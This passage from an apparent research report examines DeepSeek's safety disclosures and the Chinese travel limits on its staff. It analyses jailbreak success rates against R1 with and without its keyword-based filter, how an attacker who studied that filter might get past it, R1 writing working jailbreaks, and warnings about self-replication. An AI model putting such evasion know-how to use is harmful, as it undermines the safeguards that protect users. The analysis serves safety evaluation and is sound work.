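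According to the version in The Straits Times, some engineers at private AI companies already had to report their foreign travel plans, but did not always need permission. Under the new system, authorities select individuals by their importance to the country, rather than by seniority or employer alone. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people this would cover. They said the authorities had informed a mix of founders, researchers and executives, but the report names no one at DeepSeek who was informed.

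*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account. The Next Web goes further than Bloomberg and describes researchers at several companies surrendering their passports to their employers. That detail is uncertain because the article may have combined the new approval rule with the older story about DeepSeek.

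In September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to some executives' families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the report, says spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed Beijing's permission even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already notified several specialists of the change. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, from Slovenia, adds that the rule covered private travel. Neither account says that anyone at DeepSeek had received such a notice.

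If these reports are right, travel limits that began at DeepSeek as a company rule for some researchers became part of a national system within about a year. After that, they no longer set DeepSeek apart from Alibaba and other favoured Chinese developers.

### What the limits were meant to protect

The reported motives concern secrets, staff and the safety of travellers. According to Firstpost, Kylie Robison, a journalist at The Verge, said DeepSeek's travel limits were meant to prevent the release of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". Bloomberg's sources also said that guarding against technology leaks was a key policy goal. The Wall Street Journal's report on the industry mentions fear of detention abroad, but the accounts of DeepSeek's own rule do not.

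The evidence for poaching as a motive is more mixed. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists it among Beijing's reasons for the warnings of early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* supports it by citing the $100 million bonuses that Meta had offered to recruits from other companies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that such salaries made the restrictions unsurprising. These explanations are plausible, but they come from outsiders rather than the officials who made the rules.

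None of the reports gives an AI safety reason for the restrictions. They do not suggest that officials were trying to stop knowledge of dangerous capabilities from spreading, or that anyone at DeepSeek had planned to raise concerns abroad. The restrictions could still make it harder for a worried employee to leave and speak freely, but the reports contain no evidence that this was the aim.

DeepSeek publishes its model weights, but its employees know much of what it still keeps secret. Besides the weights, a competitor would want its training data, training software and plans for the next model. Employees may also know where DeepSeek gets its processors, a sensitive subject given the allegations that it used banned Nvidia chips. The Decoder remarks on the contrast between guarding staff and DeepSeek's open-source image.

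### How unusual the limits are

China has long controlled travel by people whose work it considers sensitive. Bloomberg's examples include prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives at state firms. State-owned companies are known to hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (*Fortune*), Nusca (2026) treats the restrictions as an attempt to protect trade secrets in the competition with the United States.

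By that standard, the method was familiar, but Bloomberg considers it unusual for the government to extend such restrictions to private firms. An AI researcher who joined a hedge fund's side project in 2023 would not have expected the same travel rules as a nuclear scientist. The change is good evidence that officials came to see leading AI staff as a national asset, but it does not show that officials disapproved of openness about risk.

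American developers also protect their secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Seoul promise to guard unreleased weights. This protection also serves safety, since a stolen model could be used for attacks. Like the Chinese restrictions, it can limit what staff share with outside researchers.

Controlling access to information is still very different from controlling travel. A company can restrict who opens its files without deciding whether an employee takes a holiday abroad, and an employee who resigns normally keeps their passport. The Next Web describes the Chinese practice as an informal exit ban without court review. It restricts people as well as information, and has reportedly extended to some families since September 2026.

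The policy also has drawbacks for the companies it is supposed to protect. Bloomberg warned that it could make recruitment harder and push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before the authorities consider them important. If that happens, DeepSeek may lose the researchers who most want to work with people in other countries.

### Evaluators and joint research

Foreign evaluators can test DeepSeek's released weights without meeting its staff, but they need the company's help to learn which tests it ran before release, what it removed from the training data, or how it plans to fix any weaknesses they find.

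A DeepSeek employee could discuss all of this on a video call without a passport, but if the company fears that the employee knows state secrets, a call carries much the same risk as a trip. Secrecy rules are therefore likely to restrict contact with foreign evaluators more than travel rules do. None of the reports describes a planned visit or call that DeepSeek cancelled for this reason.

Travel matters more for practical knowledge that people do not write down. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher named Li on the effects of visa restrictions, export controls and travel scrutiny: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." In safety testing, this could include knowing how to draw out a dangerous ability that a model does not show at the first attempt. Written instructions help, but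 experienced testers can teach this skill better by working alongside others.

Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep enough connections to move between countries, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. At DeepSeek, China's approval rule could instead restrict elite staff more than others, since it targets the people the state values most. Those people are also likely to understand the company's newest models best.

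The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, studied 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers up to V4 and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China. A foreign conference could be one of their few chances to meet safety researchers from other countries, so missing a few trips might matter more to them than to someone who had studied abroad.

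Outbound investment rules are a further obstacle to joint research. The rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders in some circumstances, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The restriction concerns exports that China prohibits. It is uncertain whether a shared safety study would ever fall under it, but a cautious company might keep its researchers at home anyway.

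### Attendance at summits and conferences

The AI Action Summit in Paris is the only foreign meeting that these reports connect with DeepSeek. Liang declined an invitation to it, according to The Asia Business Daily. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, a week before Xi's symposium and before The Wall Street Journal reported the travel warnings.

His absence is weak evidence that the state kept DeepSeek away. Officials could have advised him privately, since he had already met the premier in January, but he made no public appearances between R1's breakthrough and the symposium. His refusal also does not show whether DeepSeek sent someone else.

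There is no clear record of DeepSeek taking part in international safety meetings before it became a national champion. It did not sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, although a company could attend a summit without signing anything. It is therefore unproven that DeepSeek's new status ended an earlier role in these meetings.

The effect on scientific conferences is just as hard to measure. AI Tool Briefing argues that requiring travel approval will reduce Chinese attendance at events such as NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, but it gives no attendance figures. Officials can still allow trips, and the reports do not include the number of requests they have refused. A count of DeepSeek's speakers at foreign conferences before and after February 2025 would be much better evidence than one declined invitation.

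## The risk disclosures of September 2025

In September 2025, seven months after Xi's symposium, DeepSeek told the public more about the risks of its models than it had when it released V3 and R1. It published a guide to how it trains them, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a safety report in its supplement. The same month, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had also tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. These disclosures complicate the impression, given by the travel limits, that the company was becoming more secretive.

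### A guide for users

DeepSeek's guide, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, explains in plain language how a model learns from text and predicts the next word. DeepSeek says it wants to protect users' "right to know and control" and reduce the risks of improper use. Chow's South China Morning Post article, *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, dates the guide to 1 September.

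According to the guide, automatic filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe someone's rights before the first stage of training. Algorithms and human reviewers then look for statistical biases in the data. DeepSeek also tries to remove personal information. Filtering can reduce frontier risk if a developer removes technical texts on subjects such as dangerous pathogens, because the model then has less of that information to give users. DeepSeek's list includes no such texts, and the company doesn't say how much text its filters remove.

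The rest of the safety material is less detailed. DeepSeek states in one sentence that in the later stage of training it builds "specialized safety data to align the model with human values", but it does not describe the data or give the number of examples. It mentions red-teaming only in a list of precautions, next to internal risk management and safety assessments, and does not say who attacked which model or what they found. DeepSeek had been more specific about V3's training, publishing the learning rate for each stage.

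On misuse, DeepSeek lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. It argues that the "technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from how people apply it. This view is convenient for a developer that cannot supervise the people who download its models. It also does not account for loss of control, where the danger would come from the model's own behaviour.

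DeepSeek is more specific about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. It admits it cannot guarantee accurate answers, tells users to consult professionals on medical, legal and financial questions, and lists where its service displays warnings.

The guide refers to "legal and regulatory requirements" without naming any rule that prompted it, but its date suggests that China's new AI labeling rules may have done so. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that on 1 September, China began requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated material, under a regulation from four government bodies. The China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the regulation, which the four bodies issued in March, so DeepSeek had almost six months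 to prepare. Gizmochina's *DeepSeek now slaps AI labels on all content* (2025) describes a DeepSeek notice about the new labels.

The labelling rules probably explain the guide's timing, and they fit its passage on warnings. They explain the rest less well, because a duty to label content doesn't require a company to describe its training data. Chow links the guide more loosely to Beijing's growing oversight of the industry. DeepSeek may also have wanted to keep the transparency promise in the pledge of December 2024. The guide comes closer to keeping it than the original V3 and R1 reports did, though only in general terms.

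### The reported tests for frontier risk

The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation covering potential dangers to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek did not publish the results or respond to requests for comment. Chang and Hsiao summarised the story for DIGITIMES in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*.

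Chang and Hsiao add that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek tested its models before releasing them, as it had promised, or afterwards. It is also unclear what "frontier" meant. Testing whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen would qualify, but a concern for "social stability" could also cover rumours and political unrest.

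The same DIGITIMES article reports a warning about self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines without human oversight. The warning came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose research drew attention to updated versions of V3 and R1. It does not show that DeepSeek itself tested its models for self-replication or measured their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

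tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025) also mentions that DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks. It adds no independent support, since the site rewrote a South China Morning Post story with the help of AI.

If the claim is true, DeepSeek did look for dangerous capabilities, despite its public silence about them. Private testing would also be consistent with the Chinese industry pledge, which had included frontier risks since July 2025. But a company or its friends can easily tell a reporter that tests took place. Outsiders cannot check the claim without a method, a model name or a result, so it carries much less weight than the figures in *Nature*.

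### What the *Nature* paper admits

Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on 17 September 2025. In a short statement on ethics and safety, they acknowledge that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives. They write that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and warn that people can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

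None of this was in the report DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025. The company added the same statement to the freely available version of *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2026.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) devotes about twelve pages to safety. DeepSeek compared its R1 and V3 models with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It also tested R1 and V3 with and without its online service's filter, which it calls a risk control system.

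After each exchange, the filter compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to V3, with instructions to judge whether the answer breaks any of eleven standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. A harmful question that contains none of the keywords would not be sent to V3.

DeepSeek published V3's full instructions. Their standards prohibit advice on hacking and on making weapons, drugs or "controlled biochemicals". They also require answers to comply with "local policies" and forbid explaining how to bypass network restrictions, so the filter serves censorship as well as safety.

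### Scores with and without the filter

DeepSeek first used six public benchmarks, on subjects such as self-harm, fraud, violence and social bias. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. R1 averaged 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it, while the four outside models averaged between 92.2 and 95.3.

These averages understate the filter's importance. R1's scores on five of the benchmarks are identical in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0 without it, while the outside models scored between 72.7 and 84.0.

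DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result on HarmBench to the intellectual property questions, because R1 does not refuse requests for song lyrics. That may be part of the explanation, but the benchmark also covers other areas, and DeepSeek gives no breakdown. R1's visible reasoning also seems to have contributed. In DeepSeek's own table, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0 when the reasoning was hidden, so some of the unsafe material must have been in the reasoning rather than the final answer. This partly supports Ying and colleagues' argument that R1's visible reasoning is a weakness.

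The company then wrote its own test. Its staff composed 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 categories, from cybercrime to marriage ethics, and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions. A version of GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused. On a sample, it agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak instructions. The table gives percentages of all answers:

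| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

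R1 without its filter had the worst result on both kinds of question, and jailbreaks worked on it far more often than on any other model. With the filter, it was among the safest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to unfiltered R1 because the other models' scores included protections built into their companies' services, but people who download R1's weights do get it without the filter.

Oddly, R1 with its filter gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain questions. This is probably because jailbreak instructions are long and conspicuous, so a keyword list can easily catch them, and because the first of V3's eleven standards requires it to look for manipulation. If so, the 4.3% figure applies to well-known tricks, and an attacker who had studied the filter might do much better.

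*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all the tests are static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new methods. This matters most for the filtered results, because unfiltered R1 failed the fixed tests so often that new methods could hardly have made its results much worse.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 other languages. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. Because refusals earned most of the available points, a model that refused every question would score 80%, which is higher than unfiltered R1's score.

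### How DeepSeek summarised the results

The main paper's summary makes R1 look safer than the tables do. Guo and colleagues call R1's inherent safety "moderate" and comparable to that of GPT-4o. The two models got similar results on plain questions, but the supplement describes both as "relatively unsafe". GPT-4o was also the weakest of the four outside models on that test, and DeepSeek used its May 2024 version. But under jailbreaks, 85.9% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 30.4% of GPT-4o's.

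DeepSeek also claims that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That claim is fair only when R1 runs with the filter, which cut unsafe answers to 6.6%. Without it, R1 answered 28.9% of these questions unsafely, more than any other model in the table.

Outsiders had already found the main weakness by April 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts and seemed much less safe than V3. The researchers also got R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta. DeepSeek's safety report does not examine R1's ability to write jailbreaks.

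The earlier test by Ying and colleagues allows a rough check on DeepSeek's numbers. They got jailbreak results for R1 in line with DeepSeek's, but failure rates for V3 far above DeepSeek's 36.4%. The two teams used different questions and attacks, so both results may be correct, but the gap shows that one company's jailbreak percentage is a poor guide to how a model will hold up against someone else's methods.

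Ying and colleagues had also found that R1 was much less safe in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek asked every question in both languages, so it had the data to check this, but it published only the combined figure.

Despite these faults, this was a real disclosure. DeepSeek published numbers that made its most famous product look bad, in a paper with its founder as corresponding author. It also advised other companies that run R1 to add their own filter and supplied a working example.

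### What peer review contributed

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as apparently the first major language model to undergo peer review, in which independent experts read a paper and ask for changes before a journal such as *Nature* accepts it. In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. It also clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data it used and the model's safety.

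Peer review therefore had some effect on the safety material, though it is less clear whether the reviewers asked for the whole safety report or only for clearer explanations of tests that DeepSeek had already planned to include. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent. Without such openness, he said, it is "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial that Nature published a day after the paper came out, also argued for the practice.

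The supplement also indicates that DeepSeek did at least part of its safety assessment after releasing R1. The company took most of its public benchmark scores, including R1's, from HELM, an independent testing platform, as they stood in April 2025, almost three months after R1's release. That part of the safety report cannot show that DeepSeek tested R1 adequately before releasing it.

The April date also means that DeepSeek was still assembling this material about two months after the symposium. The state's favor had not by then stopped the company from preparing unflattering safety results for a foreign journal.

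### What DeepSeek did not publish

None of the tests in the *Nature* supplement measures a dangerous capability. For example, DeepSeek tested R1 with questions about cybercrime but did not report whether R1 could find and exploit a software flaw. It also did not report whether R1 could give a non-expert useful help with a biological weapon, or whether R1 would resist human control.

Guo and colleagues therefore give no figure for the paper's most serious warning, that R1's reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable. This is a claim about capability, which DeepSeek could have tested by asking specialists to compare R1's plans with those of a weaker model. If it did, it has not published the results.

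The warning about retraining has the same problem. DeepSeek could have trained R1 on a small set of harmful examples and reported how quickly its refusals disappeared. For an open-weight model, this test would be more useful than any measurement of the online service.

The safety results also cover only V3 and R1. They omit the seven models that DeepSeek had released without harmlessness training. The newer V3.1 is missing too, although DeepSeek had released it four weeks before the paper came out in *Nature*.

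Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models later scored the company's openness in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The center gave DeepSeek credit for listing the risks it considers, partly because of the September guide. It gave no credit for publishing risk evaluations at release, naming outside evaluators who had tested the models beforehand, or measuring how much safety training helped.

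The assessors exaggerated when they wrote that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations, since they cite the *Nature* supplement elsewhere in the same report. Their score of zero for evaluations is still correct, because their rule requires a developer to publish the results when it releases the model, and DeepSeek published R1's eight months after release.

### Why Chinese companies say little about risk

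Chang and Hsiao report an explanation from Sarah Sun, director of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She argues that American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because this helps them raise money. Chinese companies, she says, have the opposite incentive, because regulators and investors would be reluctant to accept a model with a reputation for danger.

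This fits well with DeepSeek not publishing its frontier tests. A bad result could have brought trouble with officials, and even a good one would have raised the question of why DeepSeek was worried. It also fits the user guide, which covers hallucination, a fault of every chatbot, at length and avoids the risks that would alarm a regulator.

The *Nature* paper is harder to explain with Sun's theory, because in it DeepSeek published a jailbreak failure rate of 85.9%. But DeepSeek placed that figure next to the 4.3% for its online service. A regulator who read both would learn that the service DeepSeek controlled resisted most jailbreaks and that the problem was with copies other people ran. Sun's theory may therefore hold in a narrower form: DeepSeek disclosed a danger for which it could also present a remedy. It has no comparable remedy for a dangerous capability in weights that anyone can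 download.

The part about investors is weaker. In September 2025 DeepSeek had no outside shareholders and was not known to be looking for any, so fear of scaring them off cannot have mattered much. But because it was not raising money, DeepSeek also lacked the motive that Sun ascribes to American companies. The paper's reception also gives little reason to think that candour harmed DeepSeek. According to tech360.tv, Chinese social media users celebrated the company's appearance on the cover of *Nature*, although they were applauding the science and few can have read the jailbreak table.

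The same month, a standards body linked to China's internet regulator published an updated framework that discusses self-replication, escape from human control and the misuse of open models. Frontier risk was therefore not a forbidden subject in China, and a company could have raised these subjects in the regulator's own terms. But a company reporting a danger in its own product is different from an official warning about AI in general, and the new official interest may have made companies more careful.

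Fang Liang, an expert member of the alliance behind the December 2024 pledge, emphasises what companies gain from disclosure. He said the *Nature* paper gave more "granular" detail about DeepSeek's testing, and that its success might encourage other Chinese companies to be more open, provided they want to publish in leading journals. The wish to publish in such journals is the best available explanation for the difference between the two versions of the R1 paper. DeepSeek released the January 2025 version without having to satisfy outside reviewers, and it reported no safety tests. To publish in *Nature*, the company had to satisfy them, and that version included a dozen pages of safety tests.

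State secrecy is a weaker explanation. DeepSeek had reportedly restricted its researchers' travel to protect confidential information, yet in *Nature* it disclosed R1's training cost, the design of its filter and detailed evidence of its model's weaknesses. Officials might have objected specifically to publishing results on cyberattacks, which are of obvious military interest, but no source reports that they did.

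The paper is also evidence that DeepSeek still cared about foreign criticism after it became a national champion. DeepSeek submitted the paper to a British journal and revised it in response to reviewers, who included an engineer from a Western company. In the supplement, it responded to American suspicions that it had copied OpenAI's models. It said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on their output, but that some web pages in the training data contained such text.

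If DeepSeek disclosed safety results because it hoped to publish in *Nature*, one would expect its ordinary technical reports to keep omitting such results, since no reviewers checked those reports before release.

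## What DeepSeek's staff have said about risk, and what they can say

On 7 November 2025, seven weeks after the *Nature* paper came out, DeepSeek senior researcher Chen Deli spoke about the dangers of AI at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. His remarks are the most prominent warning about AI from anyone at the company.

### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

Chen was on a panel with the heads of five other Hangzhou technology companies, including Unitree. The six companies are known in China as the "six little dragons". *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, notes that the other five sent their founders, while Liang sent Chen. The audience included Chinese policymakers and technology executives, according to the trade publication Capacity.

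The moderator was Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. He asked Chen how openness could help AI benefit society, and Chen used most of his answer to talk about risk. In the unofficial English version, Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, he divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each:

| Period | What Chen expected | What companies should be |
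|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon phase" in which people use AI to get more done | "Evangelists" who make the technology cheap and accessible |
| 5 to 10 years | AI starts to replace some jobs | "Whistleblowers" who warn which jobs and skills will lose out first |
| 10 to 20 years | AI may replace most jobs and shake the social order | "Guardians of humanity" who protect human safety and help reshape society |

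The word "whistleblowers" is potentially misleading here. Chen meant companies that warn the public about unemployment, not employees who report on their employer.

He said he was not being alarmist. He argued that earlier machines only assisted human intelligence, and that new jobs appeared as old ones disappeared. But he said AI could become smarter than humans and "a subject in society" in its own right. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim in DeepSeek's September user guide that technology is neutral.

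Chen did not think anyone could stop or slow this process. He said that some company will always push ahead, because the extra profit in AI comes from replacing human labour. By that reasoning, DeepSeek would help cause the harm he described if it reached its goal of AGI, but he did not suggest that it change course.

Later in the discussion, Chen turned to the limits of current models, which can solve very hard problems but still fail at easy ones. He expected researchers to overcome these limits within 10 to 20 years and said progress becomes "discontinuous" once AI crosses certain thresholds. Sudden jumps in ability would make it more important to test models before release, but he did not draw that conclusion. He did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or any test that DeepSeek had run on its own models.

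### How others received the warning

The response on stage was polite and brief. Feng Ji, the founder of the video game company Game Science, said DeepSeek had made him more optimistic because it offered open models at low prices. Wang closed the session by saying that people used to discuss whom AI would replace, but this panel had discussed whom it could help, which was a more positive summary than Chen's remarks supported.

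Foreign coverage focused on jobs and Chen's pessimism. *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (RTHK, 2025), a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quoted him as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its impact on society. In the Bloomberg column *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) argued that the warning deserved attention because DeepSeek rarely speaks publicly and Beijing had spent years trying to suppress the topic.

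Chinese media reported the speech, so if officials wanted to bury it, they did not succeed. DigiTimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* draws partly on a report in STAR Market Daily, a mainland Chinese financial news outlet. The Chinese technology site TMTPost also covered the speech, under the headline *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. That article is weaker evidence of what Chinese readers saw, because it is in English and closely follows Reuters' wording.

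Nine months after Xi's symposium, Chen was able to tell an audience of officials that AI might threaten human safety, so there was no complete ban on the subject. His speech is much weaker evidence that staff can dissent, because DeepSeek sent him and presumably accepted what he planned to say. He also spoke about the whole industry and mostly about the distant future, so he accused nobody. Stronger evidence that staff can speak freely would be an employee saying in public that a particular DeepSeek model was unsafe, or that the company had skipped a test.

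### Liang's interviews and his silence

When Chen spoke in Wuzhen, Liang had not appeared in public since the symposium. Press coverage from July 2026 shows no sign of a later appearance. That month, Feng (2026) described him in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* as a recluse with only a couple of photographs online.

However, Liang was reticent even before DeepSeek became a national champion. The newsletter ChinaTalk's translation of his 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication Waves calls him "seldom-seen". Waves had also interviewed him the year before. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reported that his hedge fund wanted to research AGI as well as replicate ChatGPT. The 2024 Waves article described DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven major language-model start-ups to focus on research without consumer apps, and said it had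 firmly chosen open source. Liang does not seem to have given a similar interview since R1's release, but a shy person who suddenly became famous might stop giving interviews under any government.

The fullest account of his later views is a leaked transcript of an online meeting with investors in May 2026, which went viral in China that July. Feng notes that DeepSeek did not confirm its authenticity. Bloomberg had not verified it either (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

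Even so, two accounts suggest it is broadly genuine. A month before the leak, *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026) described a four-hour investor meeting in mid-May at which Liang kept returning to the same themes of restraint and AGI. Fan and Li's unnamed sources also say that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round that July partly because Liang was frustrated with the online reports.

Liang reportedly told the investors that AGI mattered more to him than maximising profit, and that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* takes this from Reuters, which cited the state-owned outlet Yicai. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the risks of AGI "never come up" in the transcript of the four-hour conversation.

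Liang had little reason to bring up catastrophe while asking investors for money. Fear of officials is a poor explanation for the omission, because according to ChinaTalk he said in the same meeting that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That admission was far more sensitive than the kind of general warning Chen had already given at a government event. More likely, Liang was not very worried about AGI or did not expect his investors to be. In Liu's account, the greatest risk Liang named was failing to keep his team together.

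### Exit and voice

That worry about losing staff matters for safety because it gives DeepSeek's researchers some power over the company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and objecting, which he called voice.

Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if the person making it could leave and would be costly to replace. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Complaints therefore work best when people can leave but have some reason to stay. Hirschman also pointed out that leaving does not always free people from what an organisation does. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model would still live in a world where others can use it, so resignation alone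 might not satisfy someone with serious safety concerns.

Travel limits make it harder for some of DeepSeek's staff to leave for a foreign company. How much this matters depends on how many wanted to leave. The Hoover Institution found that most of the DeepSeek researchers who had trained in the United States went back to China, and that the length of their stay did not meaningfully predict whether they would return. Working abroad may therefore never have been the usual alternative to DeepSeek, though staff could criticise the company most safely from there.

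DeepSeek's staff can leave for Chinese rivals, and some have. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) says that DeepSeek marked 10 of the nearly 300 contributors to V4, or about 3%, as having left. That count excludes anyone who left before working on V4. TechNode also cites a Chinese newspaper's count of at least five core researchers who had left since the second half of 2025, from teams working on base models, reasoning, text recognition and multimodal systems. They went to Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

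Guo Daya, the first author of the *Nature* paper, is the best known of those who left. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relays a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, based on unnamed sources, that his pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. That much pay is enough to explain a move, and none of these reports attributes any departure to a disagreement over safety.

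DeepSeek itself seems to have tried to limit some of these options for leaving. Liu writes that Liang's most important demand of investors was that they neither poach his staff nor encourage them to start their own companies. The evidence is weak because Liu relies on unnamed sources, but the claim fits what else is known about Liang's priorities. If the demand was real, it would have made Tencent, which invested in June 2026, a less likely destination and made it harder for departing researchers to get start-up money from DeepSeek's backers. The demand would reflect an ordinary business interest in keeping staff, and a company without state support might make it too.

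Researchers who can move to ByteDance have leverage over pay, computing time and the choice of projects, but less over safety. A threat to leave because DeepSeek tests too little is credible only if they have somewhere better to go, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published safety framework either. A worried researcher might do better at a public institute such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has published warnings about dangerous capabilities. That would probably mean a large pay cut, and the researcher would still be in China and possibly subject to the travel rules.

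### Channels inside the company

Employees who stay at DeepSeek need someone they can tell about their concerns. In the industry pledge of December 2024, DeepSeek promised to name a leader responsible for AI safety and to set up specialist teams. The *Nature* supplement shows that some of its staff do safety work, but not that they form a permanent team or can delay a release.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek in evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026. It recommended that DeepSeek establish and publish a whistleblower policy. This suggests that eighteen months after signing the pledge, DeepSeek had not clearly told outsiders who was responsible for safety, though it could have appointed someone privately.

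The index criticises Alibaba and Z.ai in identical words, so the criticism is not unique to DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not return the institute's survey, which included sixteen questions about whistleblowing. Alibaba, xAI and the French company Mistral did not return it either. Z.ai did, so being a Chinese company did not by itself prevent an answer.

A lack of formal channels may matter less in a small company than in a large one. The 2024 Waves article describes Liang as reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions every day, like his researchers. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that the company decides its central goals collectively and that assigned tasks should take no more than half an employee's time. In a company like that, a researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing can probably say so.

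Informal access to the boss works only while he is willing to listen. A whistleblowing policy is for cases in which he won't listen or is himself the problem, which matters at DeepSeek because Liang has firm control of the company. Its researchers could in theory go to a regulator, or to the state-backed fund that holds voting shares. Nothing public shows whether anyone has done so, or what would happen to them if they did.

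### The contrast with American laboratories

Staff at American developers have objected much more visibly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned and publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. He joined its rival Anthropic the same month. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In July 2026, staff at American laboratories signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

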